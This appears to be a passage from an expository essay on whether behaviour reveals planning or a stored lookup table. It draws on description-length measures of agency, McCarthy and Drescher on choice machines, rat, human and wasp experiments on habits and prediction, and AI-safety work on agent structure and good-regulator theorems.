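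History-indexed tables would have predicted even the circles badly. Each step produces a history that has never occurred before, so an equal mixture of all such tables gives every move a one in four chance. The probability of all 25 moves is then about 1 in 10¹⁵, compared with 1 in 66 million for the 24-row tables, where the same few situations recur. Once the path is known, someone can write a history-indexed table that fits it perfectly, but that table had almost no weight in the mixture beforehand.

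The label "device" can be misleading, however. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. Yet assuming that all four directions were equally likely would have made the path about 20 times more probable than the device descriptions did. The method favoured the device descriptions only because the agent descriptions made the path even less probable.

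Because the method uses only behaviour, the label "agent" also doesn't show how a system works. Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. Its policy network picks strong moves from the current position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. By the same reasoning, a table copied from a planning program would get the same score as the program. The method thus measures the usefulness that Dennett saw in talk of goals, but it doesn't identify predictive agents.

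Another difficulty with the idealised version is that the evidence can never favour an agent over a device by more than a fixed factor. One possible device program contains a general planner, which takes any goal and works out what to do, so rewriting an agent description as a device adds only the bits needed for the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device programs that take a long time to run. But agent descriptions are not penalised for the time spent planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They propose offsetting this by, for example, counting the length of each goal twice. They give no argument for that particular penalty, and whether a borderline system such as a thermostat counts as an agent could depend on it.

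### Measuring intelligence per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, builds description length into the definition of intelligence itself. If a system can produce N independent outputs and its description takes C bits, its "intelligence density" is

I = log₂ N / C.

Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help shorten the description of the other. The main criterion is how a system's description changes as the range of questions grows. The system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of outputs, and it "knows" a subject if its description stays fixed while that number increases without limit.

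Choi applies the measure to a version of Block's machine that stores one response for each possible conversation of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, such conversations. Choosing one word out of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so a response of 100 words takes about 1,330 bits and the whole table takes about 1.3 × 10⁴⁰³ bits. Since log₂ 10⁴⁰⁰ is also about 1,330, the density is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, as Choi says. He later gives the storage as about 10⁴⁰⁰ bits, which is about a thousand times too small, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion. Counting only independent responses would reduce N and lower the density.

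By Choi's definition, log N grows much more slowly than the number of entries in a lookup table, so the density falls towards zero. The summary of results instead lists log N as growing in proportion to the number of entries, which would keep the density constant.

The growth criterion has a drawback when the range of questions is limited. Choi accepts that a circuit built to add numbers of a certain length doesn't know addition, because adding longer numbers requires a larger circuit. The 500-bit program for addition modulo 113 doesn't meet the criterion either, since it has only 12,769 questions to answer. Its density is about 174 times the table's, but neither can be extended to an unlimited range. Choi also says that one question beyond the stored range is enough to expose Block's machine. Block claimed only that his machine would last an hour, so the extra question changes the test.

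The demand for a compact program is much older than this measure. In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) proposed that a machine should have a compressed representation of its subject matter as well as the ability to converse, which would exclude a giant table. They called a later version "non-behavioural", which concedes Block's point about such conditions.

Compression isn't the same as intelligence, though. In *Compression and intelligence*, Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das (2011) warn against a naive version of the view that it is, and ask what kind of compression is needed and where. For instance, a two-part description states a rule and then lists the exceptions, as in "five black bars, except for these dots". Only the rule helps with new cases, but the total number of bits doesn't show how much of the description is rule and how much is exceptions.

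### What the length of a description leaves open

Any comparison of lengths depends on the language of description. A language with a single built-in symbol for "the noises this box made on Tuesday" would give the random box a very short program. This effect is limited for general-purpose programming languages, because a program in one can run in another with a translator added. The shortest descriptions in the two languages therefore never differ by more than the length of a translator. For addition modulo 113, a change of language would have to make a difference of more than 86,000 bits to close the gap between program and table. For the thermostat's three-row table, the choice of language can easily decide whether the table or the program is shorter.

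Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and make the broader claim that any measurement of it must be relative to a frame of reference. Hallgren (2026) argues in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* that the choice of description depends on what the observer wants to predict, and that calling something an agent is a form of "cognitive compression".

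Hallgren's example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist can describe it with an equation in which the density of each tube moves towards a set level and towards the density of neighbouring tubes. Developmental biologists describe it as pursuing goals, while cognitive scientists would probably refuse to call it an agent because it lacks memory and a representation of its goal. Hallgren holds that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, and that we don't choose between them by discovering inherent properties.

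But by Hallgren's own account, the descriptions also make different predictions, such as whether the organism responds to new disturbances in ways that simple feedback would not produce. Two compressions of the same records can't differ about those records, so different predictions about new cases are different claims about the organism. The observer's purpose affects which description is most useful, but experiments can show that some descriptions are false.

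Another limitation is that no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given behaviour. Many candidate programs run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop with the right answer. Finding a program shorter than the table proves that the table isn't the shortest description, but failing to find one is little evidence that it is. For example, the output of a pseudo-random number generator looks patternless, yet a short program and a starting number can reproduce all of it. Choi notes Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit beyond which it cannot prove that a particular string needs a program at least that long.

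Most tables have no description much shorter than themselves. A table with R rows and one-bit answers takes R bits, and there are 2^R such tables but fewer than 2^(R−10) programs more than ten bits shorter than the table. So fewer than one table in 1,024 can be compressed by more than ten bits. Choi cites a related 1949 result from Shannon that almost all functions of n yes-or-no inputs need circuits nearly as large as their tables, with about 2ⁿ/n components. For such a function, the table is about as good a description as anyone could give. Parts of ordinary competence are like this too, since someone who knows a hundred telephone numbers has no rule that generates them.

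A short program doesn't have to plan or contain a model of the world. The two-square vacuum cleaner's program has three conditional instructions, none of which predicts the results of an action. The program for addition modulo 113 doesn't compute the consequences of its answers either.

The shortest program that reproduces an agent's behaviour can even leave out prediction that the agent does carry out. The heating controller, for example, has a target of 20 °C. When the reading is 20 °C, it predicts 22 °C with the heating on and 17 °C with it off, so it switches the heating on because 22 is closer to the target. At 21 °C the predictions are 23 and 18, so it leaves the heating off. For whole-degree readings, the much shorter rule "heat if the reading is 20 °C or below" produces the same behaviour without predicting anything.

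That rule is shorter than both the table and the true account of how the controller works, so it would win a comparison by length. But only the true account shows what would happen if a technician changed the controller's heating rule.

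## How predicting and comparing outcomes differs from stored responses

The heating controller and the rule "heat if the reading is 20 °C or below" choose the same action at every whole-degree reading, but they are different kinds of machine. In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher calls the two kinds "situation-action" and "prediction-value" machinery. A situation-action machine has rules that link each kind of situation directly to an action. A prediction-value machine is a predictive agent that gives each predicted result a value and takes the action whose predicted result has the best value.

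Dennett uses the distinction in his defence of free will. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview with Reason, he compares a situation-action machine to someone who carries a list in their wallet and consults it for every important decision. If the circumstances match an entry, the person does what it says without knowing why. The alternative is a "choice machine", a name Dennett credits to Drescher, which predicts the likely outcomes of its options and chooses by how much it values them. Both machines may be fully deterministic, but Dennett thinks the choice machine is much freer because its actions depend on its values and its values depend on what it knows.

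Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* describes an agent in a simulated world that can move right, where there is fruit, or left, where there is a cliff. The program that runs the world already determines which way the agent will go. The agent still works out that moving left would take it over the edge, so it moves right. Counterfactual evaluation is therefore a real event inside the agent with real effects, even though the fall never happens. Clark's review, also titled *Good and Real*, quotes Drescher's answer to the objection that an agent whose action was predetermined did not really choose. Drescher says one might as well claim that a motor exerted no force because its turning was predetermined.

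McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, expresses the same process as a formula. Let Result(a, s) be the situation that would follow if an agent took action a in situation s. If only two actions are available, then

Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.

In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" prefers whichever situation makes him richer. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million, so he takes the first. His predictions don't have to describe the world completely, and McCarthy expects agents to use rough ones. A situation-action rule, by contrast, pairs a situation with an action and has no term for the result.

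McCarthy also accepts that the two designs can behave identically. The usual program for noughts and crosses compares possible moves, but the game has so few positions that a programmer could replace the program with a table that makes the same moves. Ken Thompson did something similar for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy concludes that whether a system chooses in his sense depends on its structure as well as its behaviour.

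### A maze of 25 cells

A small maze shows what each design has to store. Suppose a robot moves around a square grid with columns A to E and rows 1 to 5, numbered from the bottom. It moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. The grid has 40 edges between neighbouring cells, each either open or blocked by a wall.

The robot is at B2 and its goal is D1. The only wall is between B2 and C2, so the robot cannot go right. A situation-action table for this goal and this wall needs 25 rows, one for each cell, and the row for B2 contains "down".

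A planner stores a map of the walls, the goal and a search routine. The routine assigns 0 to the goal, 1 to every cell one move from the goal, 2 to every remaining cell one move from those, and so on. The planner then compares the cells that the robot could enter next. B1 is two moves from the goal, while A2 and B3 are both four moves away, so the robot goes down to B1.

The table grows quickly as more features of the maze are allowed to vary:

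| What can vary | Rows in the table | What the planner stores besides its search routine |
|---|---|---|
| starting cell | 25 | 40 map entries and a goal |
| starting cell and goal | 25 × 25 = 625 | 40 map entries and a goal |
| starting cell, goal and walls | 625 × 2⁴⁰ ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁴ | 40 map entries and a goal |

Even the largest of these tables could be built. At two bits per move, it would need about 170 terabytes, which a modest data centre could hold. By comparison, the planner stores its map in 40 bits and its goal in five.

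Now suppose someone moves the goal to B5. The planner repeats its search and finds that B3 is two moves from the new goal, while B1 and A2 are four moves away, so it sends the robot up. The 25-row table still sends the robot down. The 625-row table also sends it up, because the table already has a row for a robot at B2 with its goal at B5.

If someone instead leaves the goal at D1 and builds a wall between B1 and C1, the 625-row table fails too, because it sends the robot down to B1 and then right, into the new wall. A planner with an up-to-date map calculates that B3 is now four moves from the goal and B1 is six, so it sends the robot up. The table with 6.9 × 10¹⁴ rows also sends it up. An observer who changed only the starting cell, the goal and the walls could not tell this table from the planner.

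To tell the planner and the largest table apart, someone has to change how movement works. Suppose the new barrier is a one-way door, which the robot can pass through from C1 to B1 but not from B1 to C1. The table has no row for this maze because its rows list every edge as either open or walled. The planner can use the same search routine once someone corrects its map to show that the door works in one direction only. If any edge could have a door in either direction, each edge would have four possible conditions instead of two, so the map would grow from 40 bits to 80, and the table would grow to about 7.6 × 10²⁶ rows.

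The planner will keep sending the robot to B1 until someone, or the robot itself, corrects the map to account for the door. That one correction changes the robot's routes from many cells to many goals, including combinations nobody has tried, whereas someone maintaining the table has to find and change each affected row.

### Testing apes and rats on untried combinations

McCarthy proposed a test of this kind for apes. An ape pushes a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off one side or the other of a shelf. The prize bounces off a baffle and lands with either that ape or a rival. With a single baffle, the ape could simply learn which way to push for each setting. McCarthy therefore imagined six baffles, all visible to the ape, each with two settings. The experimenter trains the ape on 32 of the 64 combinations and then presents the rest.

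An ape that had only memorised the first 32 combinations would have to guess the other 32 and would get about 16 of them right. Its chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 4.3 billion. McCarthy thought an ape that succeeded without further trial and error could reasonably be said to predict the bounces. But that conclusion depends on how the baffles are arranged. If the last baffle always decided where the prize landed, an ape could succeed by looking at that baffle alone.

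Many psychologists in Edward Tolman's day held that learning consists of reward strengthening a link between a stimulus and a response, which amounts to filling in a small situation-action table. Tolman disagreed. In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (Tolman and Honzik, 1930), hungry rats ran a maze with fourteen choice points once a day. One group always found food at the end and made steadily fewer errors. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day, and until then it made about as many errors as the second group. Its errors then fell abruptly, and it soon did as well as the group that had found food every day.

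Tolman inferred that the rats had learned the layout during the days without food but had no reason to use it until food appeared. This is called latent learning. It is hard to explain if only reward can add entries to the table, because once food appeared, these rats improved much faster than rats fed from the start. A defender of stimulus-response links could answer that being taken out of the maze at the end was a mild reward for every rat. That might explain why the rats learned something before the food arrived, but it doesn't explain as well why so little of that learning showed.

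### Rats whose food became unpleasant

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) changed the value of a familiar reward. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for either sugar pellets or ordinary food pellets, and gave them the other kind regardless of what they did. Then, with no lever present, they made the rats averse to one of the foods by following it with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, they put the lever back but gave the rats no food for pressing it.

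Rats pressed less if they had become averse to the food they used to work for than if they had become averse to the free food. Since both groups had been ill, a general loss of appetite or fear of the apparatus does not explain the difference. Withholding food during the test was also important, because if sugar had still followed each press, a rat could have tasted it, disliked it and gradually stopped pressing without having predicted anything.

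The result counts against two simple designs. If a rat had only a link from the lever to pressing, the illness would not change that link, because it would contain no information about sugar. A rat might instead store a score for each action, say 8 for pressing and 2 for grooming, and take the action with the higher score. Researchers call this design "model-free" because it compares actions without predicting what they lead to. The score for pressing would also stay at 8, because the rat had not yet had an unpleasant result from pressing the lever. A rat that had learned that pressing brings sugar could combine this with its new dislike of sugar and press less.

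The rat can make that prediction with only two pieces of information: what pressing brings and how much it wants that outcome. It doesn't need a map like the maze planner's. The experiment doesn't show that the rat thinks several steps ahead or considers every available action.

In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unpleasant. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses now pressed less, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose food was still good. The usual interpretation is that the longer training had made pressing a habit, which the lever triggers whether or not the rat still wants the food.

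The evidence that extra training makes people's responses habitual is mixed. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A Specific Role for Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum in Human Habit Learning*, reported that people who trained longer kept responding for a snack they no longer wanted. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce habits through extended training in five experiments and failed each time. People do have habits, so these failures may mean only that laboratory training is too short or that volunteers pay too much attention to the task.

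### The two-step task in people

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, designed a task to detect whether people predict where their first choice will lead. A volunteer first chooses between two options, here called left and right. Left leads to screen X 70 per cent of the time and to screen Y 30 per cent of the time, and right does the reverse. On either screen the volunteer makes a second choice, which may earn money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so volunteers have to keep learning.

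The revealing cases are those in which the first choice leads to the less likely screen. Suppose a volunteer chooses left, unexpectedly arrives at Y and wins. Someone who just repeats whatever was followed by a reward will choose left again. Someone who wants to get back to Y and uses the odds will switch to right. The two strategies make these predictions about the next first choice:

| What happened | Repeat what was rewarded | Predict which screen will follow |
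|---|---|---|
| usual screen, win | repeat | repeat |
| usual screen, no win | switch | switch |
| unusual screen, win | repeat | switch |
| unusual screen, no win | switch | repeat |

The volunteers were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, but this tendency was weaker if the win had followed an unusual screen. Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix prediction with simple repetition. They also scanned the volunteers' brains and found that signals in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both strategies.

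Later researchers questioned whether the pattern identifies the strategy. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that some systems can produce the supposed signature of planning without working out where a choice will lead. A table with four rows is enough to illustrate the problem:

| Last screen and result | Next first choice |
|---|---|
| X, win | left |
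| X, no win | right |
| Y, win | right |
| Y, no win | left |

A volunteer who chose left, arrived at Y and won would choose right next, just as a planner would. Someone who had played long enough could learn these rows from experience and follow them without thinking about the odds.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) raised the opposite doubt in *Humans Primarily Use Model-Based Inference in the Two-Stage Task*. They argued that people who misunderstand the task may plan with a mistaken picture of it, which can make their choices look like a mixture of planning and repetition. When they gave volunteers clearer and more detailed instructions, nearly all the choices were consistent with prediction. The average choices in this task are therefore weaker evidence about the process behind them than the original design suggested, because a stored rule can produce the pattern that Daw and colleagues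 took for planning, and faulty planning can produce the pattern they took for repetition.

### Why a history-indexed table survives these tests

The rat experiments are compatible with a lookup table indexed by the animal's history, because that history includes the illness. The table can have one row for a rat that pressed a lever for sugar and later fell ill after eating sugar, and another for a rat that fell ill after eating the free food. The first row can contain "press less" and the second "keep pressing". A similar table can have rows for rats that explored a maze for ten days before they found food. The experiments do refute a small table indexed by the present stimulus alone, or a store of scores that changes only when the animal acts and receives the result.

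Anyone who proposes the history-indexed table as the actual mechanism has to explain where its entries came from. Adams and Dickinson's rats did not encounter the lever between becoming ill from sugar and being tested, so they could not have learned the right response from practice. Evolution could have given rats a general tendency to avoid foods that make them sick, but it is much less plausible that evolution supplied a separate entry for every combination of lever, laboratory food and illness. That tendency and a learned link between the lever and the food would together explain the result, but those are the two parts of a simple prediction.

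When an animal's behaviour doesn't show whether it compares outcomes, evidence from inside the animal could help. McCarthy suspected that a frog that sees two flies just reacts to them. But suppose part of the frog's brain responds distinctively to the taste of each kind of fly. If that part responded in the same way, but weakly, when the frog only saw a fly, one could interpret this as the frog imagining the taste. If the frog did this for each of two flies in turn and then consistently chose according to taste, McCarthy would accept that it compares consequences.

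*Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Rich and Wallis in which monkeys chose between two options. Rich and Wallis trained a program to identify which option a monkey's brain was representing from recordings of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Before the monkey chose, the activity alternated between the two options, and the signal for one was weak when the signal for the other was strong. This suggests that the monkeys considered the options one at a time. It doesn't show that they predicted the outcome of each, because the neurons could have been representing values the monkeys had already learned.

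### Plans that turn into habits

A system can also predict at one time and retrieve at another. Once the maze planner has labelled every cell for the goal D1, it could save the best move from each cell to save time on later trips. It would then find "down" in the row for B2 without searching. The saved moves would be correct until someone moved the goal or changed the walls. A programmer might store the goal and the map with the moves and have the robot search again whenever either changed, so the robot could switch between retrieving and predicting from one move to the next.

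McCarthy thought people do much the same. He wrote that comparing consequences is often too slow, and that practice is often meant to replace it with an automatic reaction. Evolution can also supply such reactions. A blink reflex protects an animal's eyes without the animal comparing anything. The animal would be choosing in McCarthy's sense if it weighed the risk of a scratched eye before deciding whether to go through some bushes.

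Herd and colleagues built a simulated brain that makes this change as it learns. One part proposes a plan in a single fast step. A second part can then predict the plan's likely outcome, and a third accepts or rejects the plan based on how well similar predictions have turned out. If the third part rejects the plan, the first proposes another. A fourth part compares the value of the actual result with the expected value and sends a signal that trains the parts that propose and judge plans. The part that predicts learns from the outcome itself. The standard version has 975 simulated neurons.

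As training went on, the part of the system that proposes plans got better at suggesting good ones straight away. The system considered fewer plans, became faster, and relied less on prediction. Herd and colleagues compare this with how people's actions become automatic or habitual.

They then changed the design to see what each part contributed. When the system picked its proposals at random, it could not form habits and learned more slowly, but it did better on combinations of situation and goal that they had kept out of its training. When they removed prediction altogether, the system was faster and could manage simpler tasks, but it did badly on the full one. In another version, the system predicted only the value of a result, not the result itself. This was faster than the full two-step prediction but worse on new combinations. Herd and colleagues remark that this version blurs the line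 between predicting and not predicting.

These results fit the maze example. The 625-row table is useless for any pair of cell and goal that its author left out, while a planner can handle that pair without practice. But Herd and colleagues designed their system to have both a fast route and a predictive one, so the simulation shows that one mechanism could shift between them, but does not show that human brains work this way. It also does not settle what happened in Adams's rats. Their habit may have been a stored copy of an earlier decision, or a separate link between lever and pressing may have grown stronger with each reward until it controlled their behavior.

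### The digger wasp

The most famous example of apparent foresight that turns out to be a stored routine is a wasp. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book on the brain. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. Wooldridge reported that on one occasion this happened forty times. Three rules would produce the whole performance:

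| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| the cricket is away from the entrance | drag it to the entrance |
| she has just brought the cricket to the entrance | go inside and look round |
| she comes out and the cricket is at the entrance | pull it in |

Moving the cricket always returns the wasp to the first row of the table. Dennett used the story repeatedly over about thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent.

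Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that it misrepresents the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre first reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also wrote that wasps of the same species in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Wooldridge's probable source, a popular biology book of 1931, mentioned in the same paragraph that an American wasp had broken out of the routine, but Wooldridge omitted this.

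George and Elizabeth Peckham studied that wasp, moving her grasshopper on several days. One day she took it straight in on the fifth occasion, and on another she did so after they had moved it four times. On the last day she went back inside seven times before taking it in. According to Keijzer, later studies of related wasps found anywhere from three or four repetitions to about twenty. In the most systematic study, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps by moving their prey to fifteen different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

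The repeated visits may also be useful. Walter Teschner observed in 1959 that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so a wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn another way to turn. Brockmann thought repeated visits were almost certainly an adaptation to the risk of prey getting stuck in the nest when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

Other behaviour requires much more than three rules. In the late 1930s Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a wasp that looks after several nests at once. She inspects each nest before bringing more caterpillars, and the Baerendses used plaster nests to change what she found. The number of caterpillars she saw and the size of the larva affected how many caterpillars she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. A table of her behaviour would therefore need rows for what she saw when she last inspected each nest.

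Keijzer's history shows that the wasps are more flexible than the story suggests, but flexibility doesn't require prediction. A wasp that pulls her prey straight in after four interruptions could be following a rule that changes her response after the fourth. Repeating the visit forty times doesn't rule out prediction either, since a planner that expected the prey to jam would also go in first each time.

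A better test would change the result of pulling the prey straight in, without letting the wasp try it first. For example, an experimenter could widen the tunnel while the wasp was away and let her see the change on her next visit. If she then took the prey straight in, she might have predicted that it would no longer jam, though she could also be following an evolved rule for wide tunnels.

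## What behaviour alone reveals about an inner model

An observer watching a wasp at her burrow cannot tell whether the wasp predicts that her prey will jam, because a stored routine could produce the same movements. AI safety researchers have asked more generally whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, as Scott Garrabrant put it. Roughly, behaviour is agent-like if it steers events towards a particular outcome in many surroundings. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) gives a working description of the architecture in three parts. A world model is information inside the system about how its surroundings change, including in response to its actions. A planning module proposes actions and uses the world model to predict their results. A representation of the system's values selects the best result.

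The heating controller has simple versions of all three. A history-indexed table copied from it would heat the house the same way for a day but have none of them, so the table looks like a counterexample.

One way to save the implication is to look for the architecture in a table's history as well as in the table. The copied table is then no longer a counterexample, because a predictive agent supplied its entries. But the implication becomes less useful, since an observer could infer only that there was an agent somewhere in the past. This approach may also require a very broad idea of architecture. In a discussion of John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), a commenter gave the example of a pathogen that steers a whole population towards coughing, then added that one might say something that chooses by consequences must have built it. If evolution built the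 pathogen, "architecture" has to include a process that never represents a goal.

Another approach is to set conditions that a table cannot meet. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* proposes running every policy in some large class in many environments, discarding those that perform badly, and asking how agent-like the rest are inside. A limit on description length would exclude the giant tables, though it would have to be loose enough to admit at least one real agent. Adding environments would also rule out any particular finite table, because the table would eventually lack a row it needed.

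A system that isn't a lookup table may still do no planning. For example, if every environment is a maze without loops, the rule "stay against the left wall" always finds the way out. Researchers on the project hoped to prove a theorem that would give the least amount of agent structure a system must have, based on its size, running time and performance. They had not yet stated a precise conjecture because they had not defined "amount of agent structure". They also accepted that some policies with no agent structure might perform perfectly in the long run.

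### Whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the square it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The best choice changes if someone alters either the ice or the usual place of the cheese:

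| Situation | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|
| original | 70% | 30% |
| ice reverses the mouse's choice three times out of four | 30% | 70% |
| cheese is on the left nine times out of ten | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that switches to going left when it learns of either change meets the criterion. Further experiments show that position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese, because it would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got any. If its choice no longer affected its position, it would have no reason to adjust to anything.

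Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure that identifies which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for. They prove the procedure correct under five assumptions, including that every agent in the system chooses optimally after each change.

The thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on at 17 °C if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. They treat most policies that a computer learns by trial and error the same way. The policy stops adapting when training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

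The same reasoning applies to a spinal reflex, such as pulling a hand away from something hot. If an apparatus made this movement push the hand further into the heat, the reflex would still fire. But humans who had evolved in a world where pulling away made burns worse would have had a different reflex. The reflex's agency comes from evolution, just as the thermostat's comes from its designers.

Whether a lookup table counts as adapting depends on what its rows cover. The thermostat's three-row table doesn't count. But a history-indexed table copied from a mouse that learns would have rows for histories in which the mouse had repeatedly chosen right and slid left, and those rows would contain "left". Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring a policy by putting the mouse in the same situation many times and recording what it does once it has finished learning. For as many trials as it covers,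 the table would give the same results as the mouse and so would count as adapting.

The table never changes, but it still adapts its policy if "policy" means the rule for the current trial, which is the only sense in which the mouse adapts its policy. If "policy" means the whole function from histories to actions, the mouse's policy doesn't change either, because that function already includes how the mouse responds to what it learns. The criterion therefore separates systems that respond to new consequences from those that don't, but it doesn't identify which systems predict those consequences.

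The verdict also depends on how a researcher draws the causal diagram. Kenton and colleagues draw the icy floor and the mouse's rule for choosing as variables separate from the mouse's position and choice on a particular trial. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that their procedure finds an agent when the diagram includes these extra variables but not when it omits them, although both diagrams describe essentially the same situation. It also prefers a graded measure to a yes-or-no verdict.

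### A sense of "model" that a table can satisfy

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to prove that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model of it. The paper considers a regulator that responds to events in a system and is meant to make the outcome as predictable as possible. It measures unpredictability by entropy, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied.

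Suppose a room has either a draught or sunshine. With the heating on, the room reaches 20 °C in a draught and 25 °C in sunshine. With the heating off, it reaches 15 °C in a draught and 20 °C in sunshine. A regulator that heats only when there is a draught always brings the room to 20 °C, so the entropy of the temperature is zero.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators gives the same response each time a given event occurs in the system. If a regulator's responses to the same event led to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by shifting some probability from the less common outcome to the more common one, so it would not be among the best. If two responses to the event lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random adds needless complexity.

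Conant and Ashby call this pairing of weather and response a model. In the example, the model is a lookup table with two rows, "draught, on" and "sunshine, off". The table doesn't include the fact that heating adds five degrees, so nobody could use it to predict the temperature after a wrong response. If heating produced 20 °C in any weather, the constant response "on" would also count as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection about constant policies in *General agents contain world models*.

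Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds conditions that force a regulator to store something more like a model. Information arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to select what to keep from the first stage before the second specifies its task. For example, a delivery robot might receive a traffic report in the morning and its destination at noon. The robot has to store which of two possible reports it received if they imply different chances that certain roads are blocked and the best route to some destination depends on the difference, but storing this would waste memory if the reports imply the same chances.

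Wentworth proves that a regulator that always acts optimally and stores as little as possible must keep exactly the probabilities that the first information supports. The proof assumes that, for any two different sets of probabilities, some later task would require different actions. A table indexed by history stores the whole report, so it fails the storage condition. But a smaller table could meet all the conditions by listing the best route for each combination of road probabilities and destination. The robot would then have a real model of the roads at noon and still look up its route.

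Other uses of "model" are looser. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, and offers a version of the theorem that depends on how an observer can interpret such a system. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that the meaning of "world model" is surprisingly ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

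### Recovering probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as an estimate, with a known limit on its error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They prove that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent about enough goals can work out such an estimate from its answers.

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities must not change over time. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state completely and does not choose at random. Its policy takes both a goal and a history as input, so someone can ask what it would do for different goals. A goal is a sequence of subgoals to reach now, at the next step or eventually, and it can offer alternatives, as in "repair the machine or find an engineer". The goal's depth,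 n, is the number of subgoals in its longest alternative. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose a robot in a maze has an icy square on which the action "up" works with probability 0.7. To discover this number, a questioner gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can start by moving left and then try "up" on the icy square ten times, with at most k successes. Or it can start by moving right and then make the ten tries with more than k successes. The robot can't influence the ice, and it can always get back to the square, so its best option is to pick the likelier alternative. Its first move shows which one it picked:

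| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The robot switches from right to left when k goes from 6 to 7. For an optimal robot, this happens only if the probability that "up" works is between about 0.645 and 0.741. More tries would narrow the range. The questioner can estimate all the probabilities in the maze by asking similar questions about every state and action, without ever watching the robot move.

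An imperfect robot might switch at a slightly different value of k, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each try on the ice adds two subgoals, one for trying "up" and one for the result, and the first move adds another, so fifty tries give a depth of 101. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.068. Longer goals can offset poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 901 gives the same bound.

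The bound is much less informative about rare events. If n is still 101 and δ is still 0.1, the error for an outcome with probability 0.001 could be as large as 0.0047, almost five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the conditions while knowing very little about unlikely accidents.

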